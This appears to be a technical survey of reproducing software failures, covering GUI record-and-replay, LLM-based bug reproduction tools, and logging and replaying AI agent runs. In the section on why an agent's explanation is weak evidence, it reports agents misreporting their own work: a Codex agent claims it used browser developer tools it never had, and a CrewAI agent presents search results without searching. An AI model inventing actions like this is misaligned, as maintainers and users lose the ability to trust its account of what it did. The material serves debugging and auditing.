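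Song and colleagues ran Monkey twice with the same seed on 27 apps. The two runs produced the same set of errors in 7 apps. They report that up to 74% of cases could not be reproduced, which matches the other 20 apps. However, their results mark six of these 20 as not applicable, and excluding them leaves 14 of 21 apps, or 67%. Both percentages count an app as a failure even if only one of its several errors differed between runs. In 18 of the 21 apps, at least some of the errors appeared in both runs.

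Liu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Reproducibility Issues of Monkey for GUI Testing*, measured how often individual crashes could be reproduced. They found 56 different crashes in six apps and repeated each run 200 times with the same seed, starting from a fresh emulator. A replay counted as successful if the same error occurred at the same point in Monkey's sequence. Only 36.6% of the 11,200 replays succeeded. Three crashes were reproduced in all 200 replays and ten in none. Another 3.1% of replays produced the same error at a different point, so a looser measure would not have raised the success rate much.

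The seed fixes which actions Monkey chooses, but not how Android handles them. In 54.4% of the failed replays, Android did not accept some of the actions, often because Monkey was sending them too fast. In another 20.9%, Android interpreted the same touch differently. For example, the flashcard app AnkiDroid responds differently to a tap and a long tap on a deck, and Android counted one touch as a tap in the original run and a long tap in the replay.

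Most of the other failures came from loading times. In a file manager, Monkey tapped an empty area while the file list was still loading. During the replay, the list loaded faster, so the same tap opened a folder. Menus caused similar problems because they took 60 to 150 milliseconds to open fully.

Liu and colleagues changed the interval between actions for 19 crashes and found no significant improvement. They suggest that some actions have to come after the screen loads, while others trigger the crash only if they come before. Song and colleagues tried intervals of up to 2 seconds, and up to 70% of Monkey's cases still failed.

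They then tried to record Monkey and two other automated testers with the four replay tools. RERAN and ReplayKit could not detect the artificial taps, and V2S had no touch marks to use. SARA recorded 18 crashes but reliably replayed only 3. In one of Monkey's crashes, SARA added a movement to a swipe, and the replay ended in a different crash.

### Failures that nobody could reproduce by hand

Song and colleagues studied only bugs they had reproduced by hand from the written steps, which can't be done for many real reports. They started with 116 non-crashing failures and 52 crashes, and dropped 26 and 21 of these, respectively. They did so because some crashes never appeared, some reports had unclear steps, and some apps no longer worked properly.

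This probably makes the results too optimistic for intermittent failures. For these, a replay has to get two things right:

P(failure appears) = P(replay performs the steps correctly) × P(failure occurs when the steps are correct)

The researchers kept the second probability high by choosing bugs that they could reproduce. If a bug instead appeared in only one of five correct runs, a tool that performs the steps correctly 80% of the time would reproduce it in only 16% of replays, and a maintainer who tried five times would have about a 42% chance of never seeing it. Rahman and colleagues found that this situation was common among the Firefox reports that developers could not reproduce.

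The selection could also make replay look less useful than it is. Unclear steps were one reason the researchers dropped bugs, and a recording from the user's own phone could have supplied what was missing. They could not test this because, as with LadyBug, they made all the recordings themselves after reproducing the bugs.

### How a changed interface breaks an old recording

Recordings also become outdated. Hammoudi (2016), in *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, describes each recorded step on a web page as an action, a locator and sometimes a value. The locator tells the replay tool how to find an element. Her example is a form for registering a student's car, and its recording includes these steps:

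```
type    id=FullName                      John Smith
click   //html/body/form/div/input[5]
```

The first step finds a text field by its identifier, FullName. If a developer changes the identifier to StudentName, the tool can't find the field and the replay stops, even though the form looks the same to a user.

The second step clicks the fifth input element in the form, which is the submit button. If a developer adds a phone number field below the name, the fifth element becomes the "Female" option. The replay clicks that instead, without any error message, and never submits the form. A maintainer checking for a crash on submission might wrongly conclude that the bug was gone.

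Hammoudi followed recorded tests through 453 versions of eight web applications and found 1,065 breakages. Besides locators, the causes included new pop-up boxes, values that had disappeared from a menu, and changes in how long a user stayed logged in.

In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Zhang, Yao and colleagues used a dataset of tasks that people had carried out on real websites, recorded by mid-2023. They turned one task from each of 120 sites into an automated script. When they ran the scripts in late 2024, all 120 failed.

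That result overstates the effect of age. The researchers chose the longest task on each site, and they had not run the scripts in 2023, so some might have failed from the start. In 66 cases, the automation software contributed to the failure, for example by not scrolling far enough to reach a button. In a more convincing second test, they repaired every script until it had worked at least twice. About six months later, they ran all 120 again, and 98 (81.7%) failed. The most common cause, in 50 scripts, was a small change to the page unrelated to any new feature. Another 12 failed because the site had changed the steps of the task.

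A language model can make many of the repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the broken script, the error message and a labeled screenshot, and let it suggest up to five fixes. For 81 of the 98 scripts, at least one suggestion got past the step that had failed. The rest of the script may still not have worked, and for a bug report the repair must also keep whatever triggered the bug. If a model replaces a long tap with an ordinary tap, for example, the script may run to the end without reproducing the bug.

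Some recordings cannot be repaired because the interface elements they used no longer exist. *An Initial Study on Ideal GUI Test Case Replayability* (Molnar, 2017) generated short sequences of actions for 30 versions of two desktop programs, FreeMind and jEdit. It used a hand-checked list of matching interface elements to determine whether each sequence could still run on later versions. Almost none of FreeMind's sequences could run unchanged on the next version, but most could after a repair. When jEdit went from 16 windows to 12, however, 60% of its sequences became unrepairable because elements they used had been removed. Longer sequences were more likely to break because a single missing element could break them.

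For an app that runs on the user's device, a maintainer can avoid much of this by installing the version named in the bug report and replaying the session there. That will not show whether the bug still exists in the current version. With a website, the old version may be unavailable, because the owner usually replaces it for everyone at once.

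## Rebuilding the steps from text or video when nothing was recorded

Most bug reports don't include a trace of the user's actions. The maintainer gets a written description, often with steps missing, and sometimes a screen video. Several tools try to reconstruct the trace by running the app and searching for actions that fit the text or video. The output has the same form as a recording, but some of its steps are guesses.

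### Matching a video to a map of the app

In *GIFdroid*, Feng and Chen (2022) examined 600 animated recordings of bugs from the issue trackers of open-source Android apps. Only 6.8% began at the app's launch, and most began two to seven steps before the failure. Only 25.8% marked where the user touched the screen. For the rest, a maintainer has to guess the taps, and usually also how the user reached the first screen in the recording.

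Their tool, GIFdroid, needs a map of the app's screens and the links between them, which an automated explorer makes beforehand, much as FUSION does. GIFdroid then takes three steps:

1. It finds the key frames. It compares the brightness pattern of each frame with the next one. When several frames in a row are nearly identical, the app has probably finished drawing a screen, and GIFdroid keeps one of them.
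2. It compares each key frame with every screenshot in the map and picks the most similar one.
3. It lists every route from the app's opening screen to the last screen in the video, leaving out routes that visit a screen twice. It keeps the routes that contain the most matched screens in the right order, then picks the shortest.

In Feng and Chen's example, the user goes through screens C, D, E and F, but the tool misses D and finds only C, E and F. The map has three routes from the opening screen, A, to F:

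```
A B C D E F      contains C, E, F
A B C H I F      contains C, F
A B C H I E F    contains C, E, F
```

GIFdroid picks the first route, which correctly restores D and adds the missing start. The third route fits the matched screens equally well, but GIFdroid rejects it only because it is longer. If the user had instead gone through H and I, and GIFdroid had missed both, it would still have picked the first route and wrongly included D. GIFdroid also cannot reproduce a bug that requires visiting the same screen twice.

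GIFdroid fully reproduced 50 of 61 recordings (82%), meaning that it recovered every step of the path two people had worked out by hand. Feng and Chen built the test from recordings of ordinary apps, partly because they could not find the old app versions that many real bugs required, so the result does not mean that GIFdroid triggered 50 bugs.

In a separate study, eight participants tried to reproduce ten bugs taken from real recordings. The four who received GIFdroid's steps took 65.0 seconds per bug on average. The four who had only the video took 171.4 seconds and failed in 3 of their 40 attempts. These times leave out the average of 138 seconds that GIFdroid took to produce the steps. The total time was therefore longer with GIFdroid, although a developer could do other work while it ran. A recorded trace would have made this processing unnecessary.

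### Replaying a video without a map

*ViBR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the map with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The tool first splits the video into scenes with one action each. For each scene, the model uses the screens before and after the action to identify which part the user touched. It then compares the recorded screen with the current one on the test phone. If both allow the same action, the model performs it. If they don't, it first tries to reach a matching screen. The two screens can differ in theme, language or layout, as they often do when the user and the maintainer have different phones.

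ViBR reproduced 72.0% of 44 recordings, averaged over three runs. Success meant carrying out the recorded actions and reaching the same buggy state, so this figure is closer to what a maintainer needs than GIFdroid's 82%. GIFdroid reproduced 54.5% of the same recordings after exploring each app for an hour, and V2S, which depends on visible touch marks, reproduced 47.7%. ViBR's three model calls cost about two cents per action.

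The 44 recordings were easier to reproduce than a typical collection. The researchers started with 75, kept the 38 that they could still reproduce by hand, and added six newer ones. They could not confirm some of the other 37 because the videos showed no crash or error message.

Some information is missing from a video. In one failed case, the user typed a PIN and the phone displayed asterisks, so the model could not tell which digits to enter. A touch recorder would have captured the digits, but recording them creates a privacy risk. ViBR also supports only taps, scrolling and typing, so it could not replay the rotation in the visitor-form crash.

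### Turning written steps into actions

*Prompting Is All You Need* (Feng and Chen, 2024) presents AdbGPT, which rebuilds the steps from a written report in two stages. First, a language model turns the report into a list of simple actions in the order they should be performed. For example, "Go back to bookmark after changing name" means that the renaming comes first. The model then receives a description of each screen and picks the element for the next action. If that element is not on the screen, the model picks one that might lead to it. If the report doesn't give a value for a text field, AdbGPT types "test".

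AdbGPT reproduced 81.3% of 48 reports, all of which people had already reproduced by hand. It reproduced a much lower percentage when other researchers later compared it with their own tools, including in *TreeMind* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing LLM-Based Bug Reproduction for Android Apps via Pre-Assessment of Visual Effects* (Xiao, Huang and Wu, 2026).

| Who tested AdbGPT | Test | Reproduced |
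|---|---|---|
| Feng and Chen | 48 reports, all reproducible by hand | 81.3% |
| Feng and colleagues | Text-only comparison for ViBR | 41.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 93 crash reports, success in any of five runs | 34.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 75 reports, newly installed apps | 13.3% |

Xiao and colleagues had also reproduced their reports by hand, so the 13.3% is not explained by reports that can't be reproduced. They attribute the figure to steps that reporters rarely mention, such as granting permissions and getting past a newly installed app's welcome screens. They gave AdbGPT no script for these steps, and it often got stuck on them.

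The newer tools rely more on trying actions out. TreeMind asks a model for three promising actions on each screen, performs each one, and has the model score how well the result fits the report. It then spends more time on the branches with high scores. It reproduced 60 of the 93 crashes. Xiao and colleagues' tool, LTGDroid, tries the actions that seem relevant on each screen, restoring the phone to a saved state after each attempt. The model then chooses among the actions based on their results. The researchers who reviewed LTGDroid's runs judged that it reproduced 87.5% of the 75 reports.

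LTGDroid's search took about 27 actions and 20 minutes, on average, to find a path of about 7 actions. A recorder would have captured those 7 actions as the user performed them.

### A browser agent for web bugs

REBUG, an agent described by Zhang, Pei and Papadakis (2026), in *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures*, reproduces bugs in web applications. The researchers tested it on 667 reports about Ghost (publishing), Metabase (data analysis), NocoDB (databases) and n8n (workflow automation). It handles each report in three stages:

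1. **Preparation.** A model reads the report and decides whether the procedure needs anything that a new installation lacks, such as an image to upload. It creates or downloads the files if it can, then writes a rough plan.
2. **Execution.** The agent receives a screenshot and a list of the elements on the page, chooses its next actions, and sees the results. It can take up to 20 steps, and it can depart from the plan when the page requires it.
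3. **Evaluation.** A model compares the final page with two descriptions that the researchers wrote for each report. One describes the page with the bug absent, and the other describes it with the bug present.

The main test used current versions of the applications, in which the reported bug had often disappeared. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined success in an unusual way:

Success = the agent finished the task, *and* the final page matches the bug-absent description, *and* it does not match the bug-present description

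By this measure, REBUG succeeded 49.96% of the time, averaged over the four applications. A general browser agent succeeded between 31% and 41% of the time, and scripts that a model wrote in one attempt succeeded less than 5% of the time. The paper defines the rate per run, with up to three attempts at each report, stopping after a success. But most of the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of reports (91 of 173 for n8n, for example), so the rate may instead be the share of reports with a success within three attempts.

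REBUG scored higher on two other measures, completing about 75% of its planned steps and executing about 87% of its individual actions without an error. However, a run can score well on both and still end on the wrong page.

None of these figures counts bugs that REBUG triggered. Suppose a report about a web version of the visitor form doesn't mention turning the device. The agent fills in both fields and saves the form. On a repaired version, the form saves normally and the final page matches the bug-absent description. The run counts as a success, but the procedure leaves out turning the device, the step that caused the crash.

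To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues randomly chose ten successful cases from each application and restored the versions that contained the bugs. They then reran REBUG on the same reports, this time counting a run as successful only if the final page showed the bug. It did in 39 of the 40 cases, and two of the researchers confirmed the results by hand. The other case needed a visual theme that REBUG had not set up.

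This is good evidence that success on a current version usually means REBUG can trigger the bug on an old one. With 39 of 40, the true rate for such cases is probably above 85%. The study doesn't cover the cases in which REBUG failed. It also doesn't show that the saved actions alone would trigger the bug, because the agent worked from the report again instead of replaying them.

### Where the guesses go wrong

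**Finding the right element.** Between 60% and 74% of REBUG's recorded failure causes, depending on the application, were failures to find or operate the element the agent needed. This share is probably too high, because the researchers put failed runs in this category by default when they had no explanation. A trace naming the element would have helped with some of these failures, but the agent would still have had to operate that element on a page that might have changed.

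**Missing steps.** Chen and colleagues attribute 27 of TreeMind's 33 failures to details missing from the report. TreeMind did find the missing steps for a crash in the app FakeStandby. The one-sentence report mentions rotating the screen but not that a dialog called "escape methods" must be open at the time. Three other model-based tools kept rotating the screen without opening the dialog, and none reproduced the crash within 30 minutes. TreeMind opened the dialog and rotated the screen twice, reproducing the crash in less than four minutes. A recorder that captured rotation would have needed only three lines to log these steps. For another rotation crash, in the note-taking app Markor, neither TreeMind nor the researchers could find the missing steps.

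Written steps can be ambiguous. For example, a bug report about the flashcard app AnkiDroid includes the step "Click to add an image to a field". The screen has identical image buttons for the front and the back of the card, so without a video or a trace, the maintainer has to guess which one the reporter used.

A crash can depend on existing data that the bug report doesn't mention. One crash in a notes app happens only if the user has already created a label. The report left this out, so LTGDroid never created one. Another app crashes only after the user repeats the same steps. Two tools followed the steps once, saw no crash, and moved on to other paths. TreeMind reproduced the crash because its search happened to repeat them.

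A recording of the user's actions may not capture the data the app started with. If the user created the label weeks earlier, a recording of the session with the crash does not contain that step. The recorder would also have to save the app's data, or at least the relevant part. REBUG's file preparation deals with a similar problem, and the success rate fell by 7 to 11 percentage points without that preparation.

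**Invented inputs that the app accepts.** AdbGPT tends to type "test", which fails obviously in a field that accepts only web addresses but is more misleading when the app accepts it. If a report about the apostrophe crash in Olam doesn't give the user's search term, a tool that searches for "test" will finish without a crash, and the maintainer may conclude that the bug is gone.

Models can also introduce such errors when they only rewrite a report. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) examined summaries of Mozilla reports. Each summary was divided into parts, such as the steps to reproduce and the actual behavior, and more than 60% of the parts contained incomplete or invented information. The figure combines the two problems, so it doesn't show how often the model invented a step.

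### Checking an inferred trace

An inferred trace is a hypothesis that certain steps cause the reported failure. To test it, a maintainer runs the steps on the affected version and applies the failure check. If the reported failure appears, the maintainer has a working reproduction, even if a model guessed half the steps. If it doesn't appear, the user may still be right, because the steps may be wrong, the starting data may be missing, or the failure may be intermittent.

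The tools need a failure check too, because they have to know when to stop searching. When LTGDroid's model decides that it has reproduced the bug, the tool checks again. For a crash, it looks in the error log. For other failures, it asks the model to examine the screen with a separate set of instructions. Xiao and colleagues measured what happened without this second check:

| | With the check | Without it |
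|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 88.8% | 71.2% |
| Other failures | 84.7% | 45.8% |
| All reports | 87.5% | 63.1% |

Without the check, the tool often stopped before triggering the bug. The loss was greater for failures other than crashes, which are harder to recognize.

The check must also distinguish the reported failure from others. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) reports that some tests language models wrote to expose known bugs failed because of invalid setup or malformed input in the tests rather than the bugs. An app can likewise crash for an unrelated reason during a replay, so a maintainer should compare the error and stack trace with those in the report.

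A confirmed reproduction does not prove that the user took the same steps. In a calendar app, TreeMind was supposed to scroll to a date but could not operate the date picker properly. The on-screen keyboard then appeared and shifted the layout, a tap landed in the wrong place, and the app crashed. Chen and colleagues concluded that TreeMind had reproduced the reported bug by accident. The accidental path could still help a maintainer find the fault.

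## What an AI agent's log contains and what it omits

An AI agent's harness can record each action as it happens, so a maintainer doesn't have to reconstruct the actions from a video. However, a list of actions is only part of a bug report.

*Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that trades stock. A user asks it to sell about $1,000 of Acme shares. The model enters 1000 as the number of shares, so at $190 a share the agent sells $190,000 of stock. The broker's server replies with code 200, meaning it accepted the request, so nothing raises an alert.

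### What the harness can log in one turn

One turn of the agent's loop has five stages:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive: instructions, a list of tools, the user's request and the results of earlier turns. It can save the complete text. The setup in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* also logs which stored memories the harness selected and how it inserted them.
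2. The harness sends the request to the model's provider. It can log the request exactly as sent, with sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the output. A provider may change the model behind a name, so the same setup logs both the name requested and the name the provider reports.
3. The model returns its output, in this case a call to the tool *place_order* with a quantity of 1000.
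4. The harness turns the output into an action. It can log who or what approved the action, and the exact command it ran.
5. The tool returns a result, and the harness adds it to the next context, sometimes in shortened form. It can log both versions.

In the last two stages, what the model wrote or received can differ from what happened. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Google's Gemini CLI. The model wrote a note about a code change and put some words between backticks. The command line treated those words as a command and dropped them from the note. A log with only the model's output would contain the intact note.

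Harnesses often shorten the results they pass to the model. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,074 runs of the coding agent OpenHands and found that the harness had cut off part of a file in 20,839 of them (31%). In 3,592 runs, the missing part included a line that the correct fix changes. Among these, the agent solved the task in 48.5% of the runs where it saw the line before editing the file and 35.8% of the runs where it didn't. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for task difficulty, so finding a gap in what the model read doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

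A harness may also summarize older turns to save space. Chen and colleagues describe a case in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the summary left out edits the agent had already made, and the agent started planning the task again. The OpenHands logs don't include the full context before each model call, so Mehrotra and colleagues could not rule out such summaries in those runs.

### The trajectory and its boundaries

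Over *n* turns, the contexts, outputs and results form a trajectory:

τ = (c₁, y₁, o₁), (c₂, y₂, o₂), …, (cₙ, yₙ, oₙ)

Here cₜ is the context at turn t, yₜ is the model's output, and oₜ is the environment's response. For the stock agent, a shortened, invented log of the first turn might be:

```
c1  instructions; tool list; request to sell about $1,000 of Acme
y1  place_order(symbol="Acme", side="sell", quantity=1000)
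o1  200 OK, filled: 1000 shares at $190
```

In the second turn, the model writes a closing message and calls no tool, so o₂ is empty. Three relations produce the trajectory:

yₜ = M(cₜ, θ, εₜ)

(oₜ, eₜ₊₁) = E(eₜ, yₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = H(cₜ, yₜ, oₜ)

M is the model, θ is its version and settings, and εₜ is everything else that can change its answer between calls. E is the environment, including the tools, and eₜ is the state of its files, databases and websites before the action. H is the part of the harness that builds the next context.

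The trajectory contains c, y and o, but not θ, ε or e. A maintainer can read y to see what the model answered, but also needs θ to call the model again under the same conditions and e to run the tools again. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which describes a database for agent runs, treats the model, tool versions, temperature and random seed as a separate "execution configuration" that a trajectory often includes.

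A boundary is a point where the harness calls the model, a tool or another source whose answer can differ next time. The calls to M and E in the formulas are boundaries, and so is any lookup by H of the time or a stored memory. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a recorder that saves the input and output at each boundary, along with the model version and sampling settings. The recorder numbers repeated calls, so the third call at a boundary named *agent* becomes *agent[3]*.

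In tests on small agents with simulated models, saving one call took 23 microseconds and used at most 1.44 KB. If every context repeats the earlier ones in full, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the stored text, unless the recorder saves only what changed from one context to the next.

This kind of recorder doesn't capture what happens inside a boundary, so if *place_order* looks up an account balance in a database, the balance may not be in the record. Developers also have to mark the boundaries themselves, and the recorder misses any call they forget to mark.

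### Four places to take the log

**The agent's own account** is what the model writes about its work, usually in the closing message, and it leaves out most of the detail. In *BTS-AgentBench*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave agents questions about sensor data from buildings and heating systems, with tools for looking up the readings. In 1,103 cases where an agent had checked the quality of a sensor's data, they searched for that data's identifier. The tool records contained it in all 1,103 cases, the agent's messages as a whole in 402, and the final answer in 106. The search counted only exact matches, so it missed agents that described the right sensor in words.

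**The harness** can log the contexts, the model's outputs and the tool calls, so its log is the best place to find out which decision led to which action. The log usually omits what a tool does internally. In one Codex issue that Chen and colleagues describe, a command timed out and the harness stopped the command's main process, but a second process that the command had started kept running, so the harness kept waiting for output. Its log would contain the unfinished command but not the second process.

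**The network** carries the exact request to a hosted model and the provider's reply. Recording this traffic provides a check on the harness's version of both, if the recorder can decrypt it. But Chawla and Koul point out that local document searches, memory lookups and tools inside the agent's own program may never use the network. A coding agent can read files, edit them and run tests while sending only its requests to the model. Those requests usually include earlier tool results, so the recorder may still capture what the model received from a local tool. It won't capture the full result if the harness shortened it, or disk changes the tool didn't report.

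**The sandbox or operating system** is the layer below the tools. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's tools run. A recorder at this level can capture file changes and every process, including the leftover one in the Codex example. The tool rr, which saves the results of system calls, works at this level. But a list of file writes doesn't identify the instruction or model output that led to each one. It also omits changes on other people's computers, such as the sale in the broker's database.

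A maintainer who combines these records has to know which events belong together. *A²E* (2026) describes an agent-auditing tool that uses "spans" from OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. A span records one operation, with its start, end and status. Each span can have a parent, so a tool call can be linked to the model call that triggered it. But few formats combine a run's reasoning, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes to outside systems, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

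### Agents that operate a graphical interface

Some agents use programs through the screen, as people do. Their logs contain screenshots, clicks and typed text, so they most resemble recorded user sessions. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 40 such applications. They turned open bug reports into 62 tasks and ran each task 20 times, saving screen recordings, page snapshots, prompts, actions and tool results.

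In 38% of the applications, the model picks click coordinates from a screenshot. The log may then contain positions instead of button names, as Android's raw touch recordings do. A position can also be misleading. In one example, an agent was supposed to send a greeting on WhatsApp. It typed the text and clicked where the send button appeared to be, but its own transparent status window was covering the button and received the click, so the message was never sent. An action log with only the click's coordinates would look normal. To find the fault, a maintainer would need to know which window received the click, or see a screenshot taken afterwards.

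An agent's log also differs from a recorded user session in timing. The agent takes a screenshot, waits for the model's answer and then clicks. The screen can change before the click, so the screenshot in the log does not always show the screen that the agent clicked on.

Shao and colleagues describe these problems as mismatches between the agent's state (its context, memory and past actions) and the environment's state (the windows, the focus and what is still loading). They confirmed 335 failures, 119 of which produced wrong behavior without stopping the agent. They started with 99 confirmed defects and found the rest by looking for the same mistakes in the other applications, so the total doesn't show how often users run into these failures.

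### What an agent's log lacks as a bug report

The table pairs the parts of a bug report with their counterparts in an agent's log. The last column is based on published formats and examples, since these sources contain no counts of how often each item is missing.

| Part of a bug report | Counterpart in an agent's log | Commonly absent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | Tool calls in order, with their arguments | – |
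| Starting conditions | Files, databases and websites before the run | **State of outside systems** |
| Input that triggers the failure | Everything the model received | **Full context before each call** |
| Version | Harness version, model version, sampling settings | **Exact model version and settings** |
| Environment | Operating system, tool versions, permissions | **Permissions and who granted them** |
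| Observed behavior | Tool results and the state after the run | State after the run |
| Expected behavior | The user's request and a failure check | **A statement of what should have happened** |
| Stack trace | Nested record of calls, with any errors | An error, if the failure was silent |
| Screenshots | Screenshots or page snapshots | Present mainly for agents that use a screen |
| Test case | Saved answers at each boundary, plus a failure check | The failure check |
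| Reporter's comments | Closing message and written reasoning | – |

Permissions matter because the same action can be correct for one user and a failure for another. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a sent message but not which request authorized the recipient or which company policy allowed the message. A developer may reproduce that run and still not know whether sending the message was a bug.

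Expected behavior is often the hardest part to supply. The traces in *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, include the correct values, but somebody has to know those values in advance. In ordinary use, the log's only evidence of what should have happened is usually the user's request. A person can see that "$1,000" is wrong for a sale of $190,000, but software needs a rule to compare the two. Of the 255 bug reports that Chen and colleagues studied, 108 described silent errors, in which the agent appeared to work normally and nothing warned the user.

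An empty field can also be hard to interpret. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists three possible reasons: the event didn't happen, the recorder missed it, or an older version of the log format stored it differently. The log should therefore include its format version.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Many logs include text in which the model explains what it is about to do. The explanation and the action are both parts of the model's output, yₜ. A maintainer can tell from the log that the explanation came first, but not that it caused the action. The harness normally carries out the tool call without checking whether it fits the explanation.

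Models also describe things that never happened. Chen and colleagues selected the 255 reports because each failure depended on a particular response from the model. In 20 of them, an invented statement triggered the failure, and 18 of these led to silent errors. In one Codex issue, the agent said it had run the application, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. Another agent, built with the CrewAI framework, returned what looked like web search results without running a search.

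These reports come from issue trackers, so they don't show how often models invent statements. They also concern claimed actions, which a maintainer can check against the tool records, while there is usually no separate record for checking a claimed reason. If the stock agent had written that it was converting dollars into shares, a maintainer could tell from the quantity of 1000 that it hadn't done so correctly, but not why.

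*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping observations, such as a test result, separate from interpretations, such as a model's statement that the result means a file is missing. Asking the model for its reasons afterwards produces a new output, possibly from a different context, not a memory of the original decision. The explanation can still suggest where to look, but to test whether the stated reason mattered, a maintainer has to change it and rerun that part of the task.

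### What a check of the final answer misses

In Kim and Lee's test, a simulated user usually left out a detail that the agent had to ask for, then changed the request and asked follow-up questions about the data. The evaluator checked each stage, along with the tool calls. Of 1,111 scored runs, 216 failed:

- In 123 failed runs, the final answer passed its check.
- In 79, the final answer failed, but the linked records of the task, dialogue and tool calls contained at least one more failure.
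- In 14, checking the final answer found the complete set of failures.

The linked records revealed at least one additional failure in 202 of the 216 runs (93.5%). In one run, the user first asked which sensor ranked highest in March, then changed the month to February. The agent was supposed to check the data quality of February's top sensor, but it checked March's. The final answer still passed. The tool records contain both the February ranking and the sensor identifier that the agent used next, so comparing them reveals the mistake.

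These results partly reflect the design of the test. The final answer covers only the last stage of a long conversation, so checking it alone will miss most earlier mistakes. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered much to a user. Two reviewers read a sample that included 31 failed runs, and in 30 of those both considered the answers they checked acceptable. The evaluator also knew what should have happened at every stage. Without that knowledge, failures can be much harder to find in an ordinary log, even if it contains the same tool calls.

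### How often reports about agents become tests

A maintainer ideally wants a test that fails on the faulty version of the software and passes on the repaired one. In *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?*, Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to build such tests from 201 real issues in agent software and succeeded for 50 (25%), after about 500 hours of work. In *AgentBug-Smith*, Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026) report 43 bugs and 150 hours for the same collection, but the final version of the 2025 paper still gives 50 and 500.

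The researchers chose issues with clear descriptions and a fix from the developers, so 25% may be too high for ordinary reports. But each test had to give consistent results in three attempts, a stricter standard than seeing the failure once. *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?* gives four main reasons for the unsuccessful attempts: the model's output varied, outside services had changed, the report lacked detail, or the software could not be set up properly.

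A log could help with all four reasons for failure. Saved model outputs and tool results would address the first two, recorded actions the third, and a list of software versions some of the fourth. But the paper doesn't report how many issues failed for each reason, so it is unclear how many tests better logs would have added.

Cheng and colleagues' newer system, AgentBug-Smith, builds the tests automatically. Its tests can replace answers from the model or the network with prepared ones, but they must run the faulty code itself. With the best of three models, the system reproduced 63 of 225 bugs (28%). It built a working environment for only 93, so most of its failures came before the model's answers could affect the result.

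Many bugs in agent software don't depend on a particular model response. Chen and colleagues selected their 255 reports from 3,037 widely discussed issues, and judged that the other 2,782 did not depend on a specific response. For those bugs, the software versions and setup may be more useful to a maintainer than the trajectory.

### Secrets and redaction

A log that is complete enough to reproduce a failure will often contain private data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose passwords, private records and employees' actions to developers and auditors who don't need them. An agent's log can also contain many copies of the same secret. If a tool returns a password in turn 3, the context for turn 4 includes it, and so may every later context. Removing the password only from the tool result leaves the other copies in the log.

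Chronicle redacts secrets before it writes anything to storage. This is safer than cleaning the log later, because no unredacted copy of the log exists.

As with recordings of users, masking can hide the cause of a failure. In one of Chronicle's test cases, an agent takes a refund amount from the order number. If the recorder masks the order number but keeps the amount, a maintainer sees a large refund but can't see that it matches the order number. Replacing the order number with a consistent substitute would preserve the match only if the recorder also detected the number in the amount field.

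*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a log distinguish withheld data from data the recorder never captured. In the refund case, the recorder could keep the order-number field and mark its value as removed. The maintainer would then know the number existed and could ask the user for it.

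## Four ways to replay an agent's run and what each one shows

The stock agent's log contains an order to sell 1,000 shares and the broker's reply. A maintainer can use the log to repeat the run in four ways, which differ in where the model's outputs and the tools' results come from. Full replay takes both from the log and runs only the harness. Action replay takes the model's outputs from the log but runs the tools again. A rerun uses only the original task and setup. In cut-point replay, the maintainer chooses the source for each call.

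| | Fixed by the record | Runs live | What a match proves | What a match cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | All model outputs and tool results | The harness | Given the same answers, the harness does the same thing | The model would make the same choice again |
| Cut-point replay | Every boundary the maintainer hasn't chosen to run | The chosen boundaries and the harness | The current code gives the expected result in the recorded situation | The code handles other situations |
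| Action replay | The agent's actions | The tools and the environment | The actions lead from this starting state to the recorded results | The agent would choose these actions again |
| Rerun | The task and the setup | Everything | The failure can still happen | The failure has the same cause as before |

Whether two runs match depends on what the maintainer compares. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists five levels of comparison, from the final decision alone to every tool call with its arguments and results. Two runs of the stock agent could match on the names of the tools they called, even if one sold 1,000 shares and the other sold 5.

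### Full replay

Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, presents agrepl, a tool that replays an agent's network traffic:

1. The user starts the agent through agrepl, which places a proxy between the agent and the network. A proxy is a program that passes messages along and can keep copies. Most of the traffic is encrypted, so agrepl creates a security certificate on the user's computer that lets the proxy read it.
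2. The proxy saves every request with its reply, including calls to the model and to outside services.
3. To replay the run, agrepl starts the original command again. It computes a key for each request the agent makes and returns the saved reply with the same key.
4. During the replay, agrepl blocks access to the outside network, so no request can reach a live server.

The developer doesn't have to change the agent's code. The agrepl project page suggests attaching the saved file to a bug ticket. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes the same use for Docker's own agent software, where a user records the failing session and the support team replays it on their machines. This resembles the capture tool that Zimmermann and colleagues wanted for human users.

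The key determines which requests count as the same. In Bernstein's *deterministic replay*, the documentation of another agent tool, the key for a model call has five parts:

key = (model, prompt, provider, temperature, maximum output length)

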